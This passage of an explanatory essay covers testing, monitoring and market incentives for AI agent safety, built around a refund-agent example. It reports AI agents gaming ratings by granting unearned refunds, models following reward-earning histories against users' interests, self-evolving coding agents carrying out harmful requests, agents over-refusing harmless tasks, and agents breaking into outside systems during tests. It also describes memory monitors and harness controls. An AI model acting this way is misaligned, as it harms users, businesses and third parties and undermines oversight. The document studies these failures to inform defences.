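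Tests in which neither version fails can't show how the two failure rates compare. The shop needs harder requests, on which both versions sometimes fail. If each version fails 40 times on the same number of hard requests, and the failures are independent, the shop can be 95% confident that the new version fails at most about 1.5 times as often on them. It must then assume that the same ratio holds for ordinary requests.

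Running both versions on the same requests can also save most of the grading. Suppose clerks have graded the old version's decisions on 30,000 different saved requests and found no forbidden payment. A program can compare the new version's decisions with the old ones. Where both versions pay the same customer the same amount, the old grade still applies. If they differ on 1% of the requests, the clerks have 300 cases to grade, which takes five hours instead of 500. If the clerks find no forbidden payment in those either, the new version has its own 30,000 clean runs and the shop doesn't need to assume a value for *k*.

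This is the cheapest good evidence the shop can get about a new version, but any mistake the clerks missed the first time will go unnoticed again. A saved conversation also can't continue if the new version asks the customer something the old version didn't. And if staff keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passes these requests, the result will make the agent look better than it is, so the shop should replace some of the requests each time.

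### Agents that change through use

Some agents alter parts of themselves as they work, by saving lessons from past jobs, writing new tools or reorganising the steps they follow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the word "misevolution" for changes like these that make an agent harmful without anyone intending it.

One of their experiments closely resembles the refund shop. A customer service agent went through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, saving its actions and the ratings it received so that it could consult them later. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behavior was steady until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A tester who approved the agent at round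 50 would have had no warning. Because each check used only ten requests, the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often it does.

In a larger experiment, the researchers wrote 40 histories of past actions and feedback and gave them to agents based on seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, even though this went against the interests of the user or the company. Without the histories, none of them did. Since the researchers wrote the histories to encourage this behavior, the figure isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

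The researchers also measured how coding agents responded to requests for harmful programs, before and after the agents improved themselves on ordinary programming tasks. They tried to repair the agents with extra instructions, telling one to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the other to consider safety when it chose between draft answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | After attempted repair |
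|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither repair came close to restoring the original behaviour. After one model had trained itself, extra safety training raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. It worked better to tell agents to check for danger when deciding whether to adopt outside software. One model's refusals of software with hidden malicious code rose from 7% to 69%, but it still accepted almost a third.

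Later experiments suggest that even a memory of harmless successes can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models save experience only from harmless tasks, then tested them on three sets of harmful ones. The agents were less safe with this experience in all 21 comparisons. On one set of web-browsing tasks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

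To check whether the longer prompt alone caused this, the researchers replaced the saved experience with additional instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then scored 38%, almost the same as at the start. The researchers' explanation is that the saved experience consists of examples of completing tasks, with few examples of refusing them. No model returned to its original level of safety as it gathered more experience. Saving examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused more harmless tasks too. At the shop, the agent would deny refunds to customers who were owed them.

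*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested memories containing deliberately misleading material and also found that fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough.

An operator who sees more failures over time still has to find out whether the agent's memory or the customers caused them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's violations increased, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

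One way to check whether an agent's memory causes safety violations is to save copies of the memory at different stages and run the same test requests with each copy, without letting the tests add to it. Testers also run the requests on an agent with no memory. They attribute a violation to the memory only if the agent without memory behaves safely and the unsafe content can be traced to something stored.

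They tested this with eight memory designs in two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registry. Violations caused by memory rose to 30% to 50% of test requests when the agent searched widely through a long history, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% when it kept only recent messages. The researchers had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so everyday rates would be lower. In a separate test on agents with access to a user's files and passwords, all seven combinations of model and platform became less safe as harmless material accumulated. The change was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, so better models may reduce the problem.

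The refund shop could use the same method every week, running its 300 scenarios with and without the agent's current memory. Erasing the memory after each request would be even easier. The agent can look up a customer's earlier complaints in the order record, so it would lose little, and the shop would have one less kind of change to track.

### A procedure for updates

The shop can handle most updates with six steps:

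1. Record the exact configuration, including a dated copy of the memory if the agent keeps one.
2. Decide in advance which changes require which checks. A new model or new instructions should trigger the comparison on saved requests. A new tool or permission should also trigger a review of the proof about the caps. A shift in the mix of real requests calls for new test requests, even if the software is the same.
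3. Run those checks before the new version deals with any customers, much as RobotCorp would bar a changed coding agent from merging code until the company had repeated its checks.
4. Give the new version a small share of the requests and leave the rest to the old one.
5. Monitor it against thresholds that the shop set beforehand.
6. If it crosses a threshold, return to the old version, with the old memory.

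The second step matters because retesting on a fixed timetable leaves too many versions untested. The shop releases a new version every two weeks, so the three-month retests that AIUC-1 requires would skip five or six versions between tests.

Releasing the new version to a small share of requests is likely to reveal only frequent failures. If it receives 5% of requests, it handles about 33 a day and reaches 300 in nine days. A version that failed on 1 request in 100 would have a 95% chance of making at least one forbidden payment in those 300 requests. For a version that failed on 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate the shop claims, the chance would be only 26%. The trial would also take up most of a two-week update cycle, which is another reason to update less often.

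After full release, the shop can count forbidden payments. A version that only just meets the claim makes about one every two weeks. If the shop returns to the old version after four forbidden payments within two weeks, it will wrongly withdraw such a version about 1.5% of the time. A version ten times as bad would reach four after about six days on average, if the clerks notice every forbidden payment. Choosing the number beforehand is important because a manager who likes the new version can easily explain away the fourth failure.

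The shop can go back to the old version only if that version still exists. It should ask how long its supplier will keep the old model available, and check that the old version still works with any tools that have changed since.

### Medical devices that may change by plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a system for approving changes to medical devices in advance. A device's maker can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the planned modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) says the changes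 can include retraining the model, accepting new kinds of input and slightly adapting the intended use.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found plans for only 28 of the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%.

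A completed update to Fibresolve shows how the system works. Fibresolve helps doctors recognise a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, from chest scans, and its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan had fixed the test in advance. The new version would pass if the researchers could rule out a drop of more than ten percentage points in either the share of sick patients it detected or the share of other patients it correctly cleared.

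It passed easily. The share of sick patients detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share of others correctly cleared rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients. That figure slightly overstates their similarity because the system uses the old version whenever a patient's lung capacity is missing, so agreement was guaranteed for 29 of the 300 patients.

The study is a good model for the refund shop because the manufacturer set the margin beforehand, compared the versions case by case and kept the old one in service as a fallback. But the margin was so wide that a new version could have passed while missing about a quarter of the sick patients the old one found. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, also reused the patients from the first version's main study.

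The FDA has had little experience with medical software that keeps changing. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it reaches the market, notes that makers generally lock their devices once they are authorised, and that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual deterioration because such deterioration isn't a reportable event. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices and questions whether its approach will suit them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper suggesting that makers of generative devices could repeat benchmark tests after a modification. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for AI models that grade other models.

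The refund shop also can't control updates the way a device maker can, because its supplier decides when to replace the model. The shop would have to put a change plan into its contract with the supplier.

### Safety cases that respond to live data

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, ties monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the company has reason to doubt that claim, even if nobody has been hurt. The refund shop could track the share of the agent's proposed refunds that managers refuse. If the safety case is based on a share of at most 2% and the figure reaches 5%, the shop should investigate without waiting to find four forbidden payments.

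*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses such indicators to update a numerical confidence in each claim. Confidence rises while nothing goes wrong and drops promptly after a violation. The method gives up exact Bayesian updating to respond faster.

In an exact calculation for the refund agent, a failure would also shift the result more than a success. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent fails on 1 request in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A day of 667 requests with no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of about 1.8. A single forbidden payment favours the higher rate by a factor of ten, so it takes nearly four days without failures to offset it.

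Herd and Heinemann demonstrated their method in a simulation of a driving assistant that detects traffic cones, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real drivers, faulty sensors and poorly chosen indicators.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for the most capable AI models. Their system would link the claims in a safety case to live indicators and identify which parts of the argument need revision when something changes. They illustrated it with a template for a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but this does not show that a company can keep such a case up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a related method, ReASSURE, which traces the parts of a safety case that an update affects and uses estimated costs to decide which evidence to renew first.

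Lee and colleagues explain that such systems are hard to run on a large scale because live data can produce more evidence than anyone can check, updating the argument automatically is computationally difficult, and there are no common standards for the indicators. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that researchers still need to develop principled rules for when live evidence should strengthen or invalidate a claim. Of these approaches, the FDA's has the best practical record, and it relies more on tests before release than on live data.

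### Harm that comes before the alarm

This monitoring detects harm only after somebody has suffered it. If the fourth forbidden payment triggers a return to the old version, the shop has already made all four. For refunds, this isn't very serious, because four payments cost the shop at most $800. If the clerks notice only half of all forbidden payments, a version ten times as bad as claimed would make about eight before the alarm, costing up to $1,600.

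A fraudster who discovers a weakness in a new version could do much more damage, but the caps limit it. During the small release, the shop can give the new version its own daily limit of $1,000, which is 5% of the full cap. The shop could then lose at most $9,000 through the new version over nine days.

Some monitors also act before harm occurs. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that examines what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent replies. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university registry, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings in the first setting and about 60% in the second were false alarms. A harness could respond to a warning by having the agent answer without its memory, so a false alarm would have fairly minor consequences.

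The objection is much stronger when a single failure is irreversible. If the agent emails a customer's address to her violent former husband, the shop can't undo the harm by restoring last week's version, and a release to 5% of customers only makes it less likely that she is among them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate agents, treats monitoring after deployment as necessary but no substitute for evidence gathered beforehand. For such harms, the shop needs a control that prevents even the first failure. A harness that lets the agent send order details only to the email address on the order would block this message under any version of the model.

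## Whether customers reward proven safety

A supplier that proves, tests, logs and certifies its agent spends money and time that a careless rival saves. The prediction that such suppliers will win holds only if buyers repay them, which requires five things to be true:

1. Buyers care about safety enough to let it affect what they buy.
2. They can tell good evidence from bad.
3. Good evidence costs sellers of unsafe agents more than it costs sellers of safe ones.
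4. Buyers don't accept a famous brand, a low price or an indemnity (a promise to pay for damage) in place of evidence.
5. The extra sales are worth more than those the supplier loses while it gathers the evidence.

The argument needs all five. Somebody who gave each an independent 80% chance should give the whole set only about a 33% chance (0.8^5).

### How unsafe agents can drive out safe ones

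In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars, and Americans call the bad ones lemons.

Suppose a retailer would pay $50,000 a year for a safe refund agent and $10,000 for an unsafe one. The safe agent costs its supplier $35,000 a year, because people have to check and correct it, and the unsafe one costs $5,000. If half the agents on sale are safe and the retailer can't tell which, it will offer the average value, $30,000. Suppliers of safe agents would lose $5,000 at that price, so they leave the market. Retailers then realise that only unsafe agents remain, and the price falls to $10,000. No safe agents are sold, even though a retailer would pay $50,000 for one it knew was safe and a supplier would accept $35,000.

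Sellers of safe agents can distinguish themselves by passing a test that sellers of unsafe agents would expect to lose money on. Suppose a laboratory charges $8,000 for a test that only 5% of unsafe agents pass, and passing raises an agent's price from $10,000 to $50,000. For a seller with an unsafe agent and one customer, a 5% chance of an extra $40,000 is worth $2,000, so the test isn't worth taking. If 80% of unsafe agents could pass, the chance would be worth $32,000. Sellers of unsafe agents would then take the test too, and buyers would learn little from a pass.

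Even the strict test stops working when a supplier has many customers, because one pass can convince all of them. With five customers, the 5% chance of passing is worth $10,000, which is more than the fee. A large supplier can therefore afford to retake the test until it passes, unless the laboratory publishes failures as well as passes. A test of 30,000 independent runs is much harder to pass by luck. An agent that fails on 1 request in 1,000 has less than a one in a trillion chance of completing it without a failure.

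Good evidence can cost unsafe sellers more than safe ones, but only if someone other than the seller counts the failures and the attempts. Delve's customers allegedly received audit reports that would have cost good and bad companies the same amount.

Economists also predict that if every supplier can prove its agent's quality at no cost, and buyers know this, all but the worst supplier will publish their results. The supplier with the best agent publishes first. Buyers then expect less of the others, so the best of those publishes too, and this continues until only the worst supplier is left, which gains nothing by publishing. Buyers should therefore assume that an agent is unsafe if its supplier publishes nothing.

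Grading 30,000 agent runs takes 500 hours, so a silent supplier may have a good agent but no test results. Even when the evidence already exists, the prediction that silence signals poor quality can fail. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose from 2011 whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posting. Restaurants with worse grades generally posted less, as the theory predicts. But among those with an A, the cleaner ones were less likely to post, so a diner who assumed the worst of every silent restaurant would have avoided some of the cleanest. The researchers think the best restaurants stayed silent to suggest that they didn't need a grade.

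### What the suppliers of thirty agents publish

If buyers avoided AI agents without published safety results, most suppliers would publish them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, checked whether they do. They chose 30 general-purpose agents from 95 candidates. Each could act with little supervision and had either a large public following or a large or prominent developer. Seven experts recorded 45 items of information about each agent from public sources, without testing the agents, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four gave substantive comments.

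| Public information, as of 31 December 2025 | Agents with it | Agents without it |
|---|---|---|
| A system card (a report on safety and abilities) about the agent itself | 4 | 26 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 | 25 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 | 23 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 | 21 |
| Compliance with standards such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 | 25 | 5 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index documents third-party testing for three agents (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex) and has no information about it for 23, so that row doesn't add up to 30.

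These figures don't show that the other suppliers didn't test. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they saw no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that nothing existed. A supplier may show its results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. That could explain why agents for businesses had the biggest gaps, with nothing public for 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat agents.

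Still, a supplier has little reason to hide a test result that would win customers. Suppliers publish certificates for their organisation roughly six times as often as system cards for their agents. The software company HubSpot, for example, lists compliance certifications for its agent builder and says that an outside firm tried to break into it, but gives neither the methods nor the results. This is moderate evidence that many buyers accept general assurances in place of test results for the agent itself. The index closed before the incidents of 2026, so what suppliers publish may have changed since.

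Some buyers choose a supplier before comparing any evidence. In Gerut (2025), *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*, Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham says the hospital group would rather buy agents from its existing software vendors, such as Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow, and build its own only to fill gaps. This avoids duplicating work, but it gives a newcomer with better safety evidence little chance to compete.

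### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurants provide better evidence of how customers respond to visible safety ratings. Los Angeles County had inspected kitchens for years without displaying the results to diners. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors issued cards marked A, B or C for restaurant windows. Some cities in the county made posting the cards compulsory at once, while others left it voluntary for months.

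In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used tax records to compare individual restaurants' quarterly revenue before and after the cards. Inspectors arrived at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth almost $15,000 a year.

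Diners presumably wanted to avoid food poisoning before 1998 too, but that preference had no effect until they could read the inspection results. The cards also had a standard format and came from an inspector the restaurant hadn't chosen. Buyers of AI agents have nothing comparable. An advantage of about 5% over a competitor with a B is a useful reward, but it wouldn't decide who wins the market.

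Average inspection scores also rose by 5.3% where posting was compulsory. Either kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more generous. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

That famous finding is probably wrong. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked around 1994, so admissions were already falling when the grade cards were introduced. Applying the original method to neighbouring counties that hadn't introduced grades also produced the same apparent effect.

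Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was clear compared with central and northern California but not with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved kitchens nearby. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removes the evidence of an effect. The critics have the better case, because improvements that spread from Los Angeles in 1998 can't explain a decline that began years earlier.

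Ho and colleagues did not re-examine or dispute the revenue figures. But without the hospital result, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. Customers clearly rewarded better grades, but may have got less extra safety than they thought.

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain encouraged good hygiene even without cards, although franchised branches relied on the others to maintain the chain's reputation. The cards still produced a significant further improvement. A small company that builds an agent on a famous laboratory's model is like a franchisee, because it benefits from the laboratory's name while the laboratory bears part of the damage if the agent misbehaves.

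### Do certified companies do better?

A study of ISO 9001, the international quality management standard, seems at first to support the prediction about winners more strongly. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived grew faster.

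But the companies chose whether to adopt the standard, whereas inspectors decided when a restaurant got its card. Matching can remove differences that researchers can measure, such as size and industry, but not the advantage of having better managers or expecting a large order. If well-run companies are more likely to seek certification, they would have survived more often than other companies even without it.

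Some customers also buy only from certified suppliers. The certificate brings in business from them, but they are paying for the certificate itself, which concerns how a company manages quality rather than how good its products are. A certificate can be a poor guide to quality. Untrustworthy websites, for example, were more likely than others to carry TRUSTe's privacy seal. So the ISO 9001 study is better evidence that certificates bring in business than that safety does.

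### What Anthropic's growth shows

Anthropic is the best-known company to claim that safety attracts customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune, "Businesses value trust and reliability" (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). The company's annual revenue rate was then approaching $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 revenue, and it had reached $14 billion by February 2026.

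Kahn's article contains one of the few reports of buyers acting on safety. Nick Johnston of Salesforce said that the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's model more secure than competing models. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because Salesforce did make the deal, although Johnston works for a company that sells products built on the model.

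But Kahn concludes that Claude, Anthropic's model, was winning business customers largely because it did their work better. The design company Figma chose it for writing code, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, chose it for spreadsheets and presentations. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time it took to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to minutes. None of these accounts mentions safety evidence.

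We can't tell from market share which of the two explanations is right. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, published a survey that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third and OpenAI's at 25%, but OpenAI disputes the figures. According to data the companies gave investors, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from selling API access to its models, and OpenAI earned $2.9 billion. Anyone who credits safety for Anthropic's success would also have to explain why OpenAI did almost as well.

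It is hard to tell whether customers reward proven safety, partly because safety and quality overlap. An agent that follows a company's refund policy exactly is both safer and more useful, and customers may pay for its reliability without asking how often it does serious harm. To measure how much customers value the evidence itself, researchers would have to offer them two agents with the same abilities and price, only one of which comes with a strong safety test report.

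Price could also weaken the reward. Kahn reports that rival models were considerably cheaper and businesses were paying more for a slight advantage in accuracy. If that advantage shrinks, the customers it attracted may leave, but those who came for safety should stay.

### How buyers reacted to the incidents of 2026

The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 gave buyers a strong reason to demand better evidence. A column from The Economist, republished by Mint, argues that the incidents helped put companies off agents. Jared Sine of GoDaddy, an internet company that is trying to bring order to the use of agents, told the columnist that one bad experience is enough to stop a firm from ever coming back.

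The column gives no figures on purchases of agents, but it shows where investors expect money to go. Shares in the two biggest cybersecurity companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, had roughly doubled since the start of the year. Cyera, which sells protection against data leaks and unauthorised tool use, had quadrupled in value to $12 billion in 18 months. Cyera says a lack of trust has stalled the adoption of AI, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a remedy.

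These gains went to companies that sell controls, not to agent suppliers with better evidence. Buyers may have reacted as Akerlof's model predicts, by treating all agents as suspect and paying somebody else to restrain them. That can be sensible. The refund shop's payment caps hold whatever the agent does, so the shop needs less proof from the agent's supplier. But strong demand for safety can then leave the supplier of a safe agent with no advantage.

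Before the incidents, Gerut reported that Dev Rishi of the security company Rubrik had interviewed executives at 180 companies. About half of the companies were still experimenting with agents, and 13% were expanding them across the company. Rishi named security and governance as the main obstacle. Rubrik sells products for this problem, and an executive whose project has no clear use may find it easier to blame security.

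### What contracts and insurers demand

Buyers could turn their concern into a reward by writing it into contracts. In an opinion piece for Observer, an adviser to companies urges the largest buyers to agree on minimum terms for suppliers of AI:

- independent test results that concern the intended use
- access to evidence after an incident
- repairs when an agreed control fails
- the right to suspend the agent in the meantime

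These terms would help even a small buyer that can't judge a test report, because suppliers would build their products to satisfy large buyers. But the adviser recommends them because they aren't yet common practice. He says companies don't agree on what proper oversight of agents is or what counts as an incident. PACT AI, a group launched in the summer of 2026 to promote independent verification, includes the National Retail Federation and two health systems. Its influence will depend on whether members refuse to buy from suppliers that don't comply.

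Public buyers have gone further in at least one case. A White House memorandum of April 2025 told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The agencies are responsible for the testing, but a supplier that provides relevant test results saves them work.

Insurers can reward proven safety by making cover depend on evidence. According to the Observer piece, insurers made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a condition of cyber insurance, and companies that wanted cover installed it. AIUC is trying something similar with AIUC-1.

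Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, standard wording from the data company Verisk has allowed American insurers to exclude losses from generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the buyer to pay for the damage, which should make it care more about safety. But a blanket exclusion applies however safe the agent is, so if the shop's policy has one, 30,000 clean test runs won't restore its cover. Insurers would reward evidence of safety only if they waived the exclusion, or charged less, for agents that passed a good test.

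### The cost of waiting

Even when buyers pay more for evidence of safety, a supplier may lose more than it gains if producing that evidence delays the release. Suppose proof of safety raised an agent's revenue by 5% for a year, about the advantage that an A hygiene grade gives a Los Angeles restaurant over a B. An 18-day delay would cancel the gain if the supplier sold nothing in the meantime. If the agent became obsolete after seven weeks, a delay of two and a half days would be enough. A supplier that can keep selling its previous version loses much less, because it gives up only the extra revenue from the new one.

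Waiting costs a company more revenue when it is growing fast. If revenue grows tenfold every year and a month's delay pushes all later growth back by a month, revenue will be about 17% lower at every later date. Amodei has described this pressure himself, saying in an interview that Anthropic makes it "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

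His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was more precise in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published. She said safety and business had been entirely aligned until recently, because companies dislike unpredictable products, but that there is now tension over timing. Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class model because of the danger of cyberattacks, and customers who supported the caution in principle still wanted access.

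This is stronger evidence than the general statements that safety sells, because it goes against the speaker's commercial message. It also suggests that buyers reward safety most readily when it makes the product work better, and least readily when it prevents them from getting a more capable product.

### Harm to people who buy nothing

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and into Australia's Medicare portal during internal research. Neither victim had bought the agent that broke in, so neither could have protected itself by choosing a safer one. Buyers' demand for safety offers little protection to third parties like these, even if every buyer is well informed.

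Suppose an agent causes outsiders $50,000 of harm a year on average, and a control costing $10,000 would prevent it. If the agent's buyer bears only $2,000 of that harm, through complaints, it has no financial reason to pay for the control. If the buyer were liable for the full $50,000, it would save money by installing the control, and it would look for a supplier that could prove the control worked.

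But victims have to discover the harm, trace it to the agent and win their case. If they recover only a tenth of their losses, the buyer expects to pay $5,000 in damages, or $7,000 including the cost of complaints, and the control still isn't worth buying. Tracing an agent is often hard. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browser traffic, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify their source.

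Regulators can enforce a mandatory rule without waiting for a victim to sue. They could require the $10,000 control, or require agents to identify themselves, which would also make lawsuits easier. The main argument against rules is that regulators may choose the wrong control, or one designed for older agents, and impose its cost on suppliers whose agents don't pose the danger it addresses. Buyers know their own uses better than regulators do, and can change a contract faster than a legislature can change a law. Suppliers may also satisfy a badly written rule with paperwork alone.

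Rules can also help buyers put pressure on suppliers. In Los Angeles, the county required the inspections and the grade cards, and customers then decided where to eat. Restaurants with an A gained 5.7% in revenue where posting the card was compulsory and 3.3% where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie suspect that diners in the voluntary areas didn't realise posting was optional, which made it easier for restaurants to hide bad grades. A similar rule for agents could require suppliers to publish the number of test runs, the failures and the earlier attempts in a standard format.

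Suppliers may resist talking frankly about danger because it can frighten customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the airline industry stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and argues that voicing a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing. Airlines can stay silent because regulators certify their aircraft and official investigators publish reports on crashes. Suppliers of agents have no such system. A common reporting rule would also remove the disadvantage of being the only supplier to publish its failures.

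Publishing test results works best for harm that the buyer suffers. A retailer that loses $180 on every forbidden refund has good reason to read a report on how often they occur. It has much less reason to pay for proof that the agent won't send a shopper's address to a stranger, because the shopper suffers most of that harm. The retailer's incentive to prevent such leaks has to come mainly from liability or from a rule that requires safeguards.
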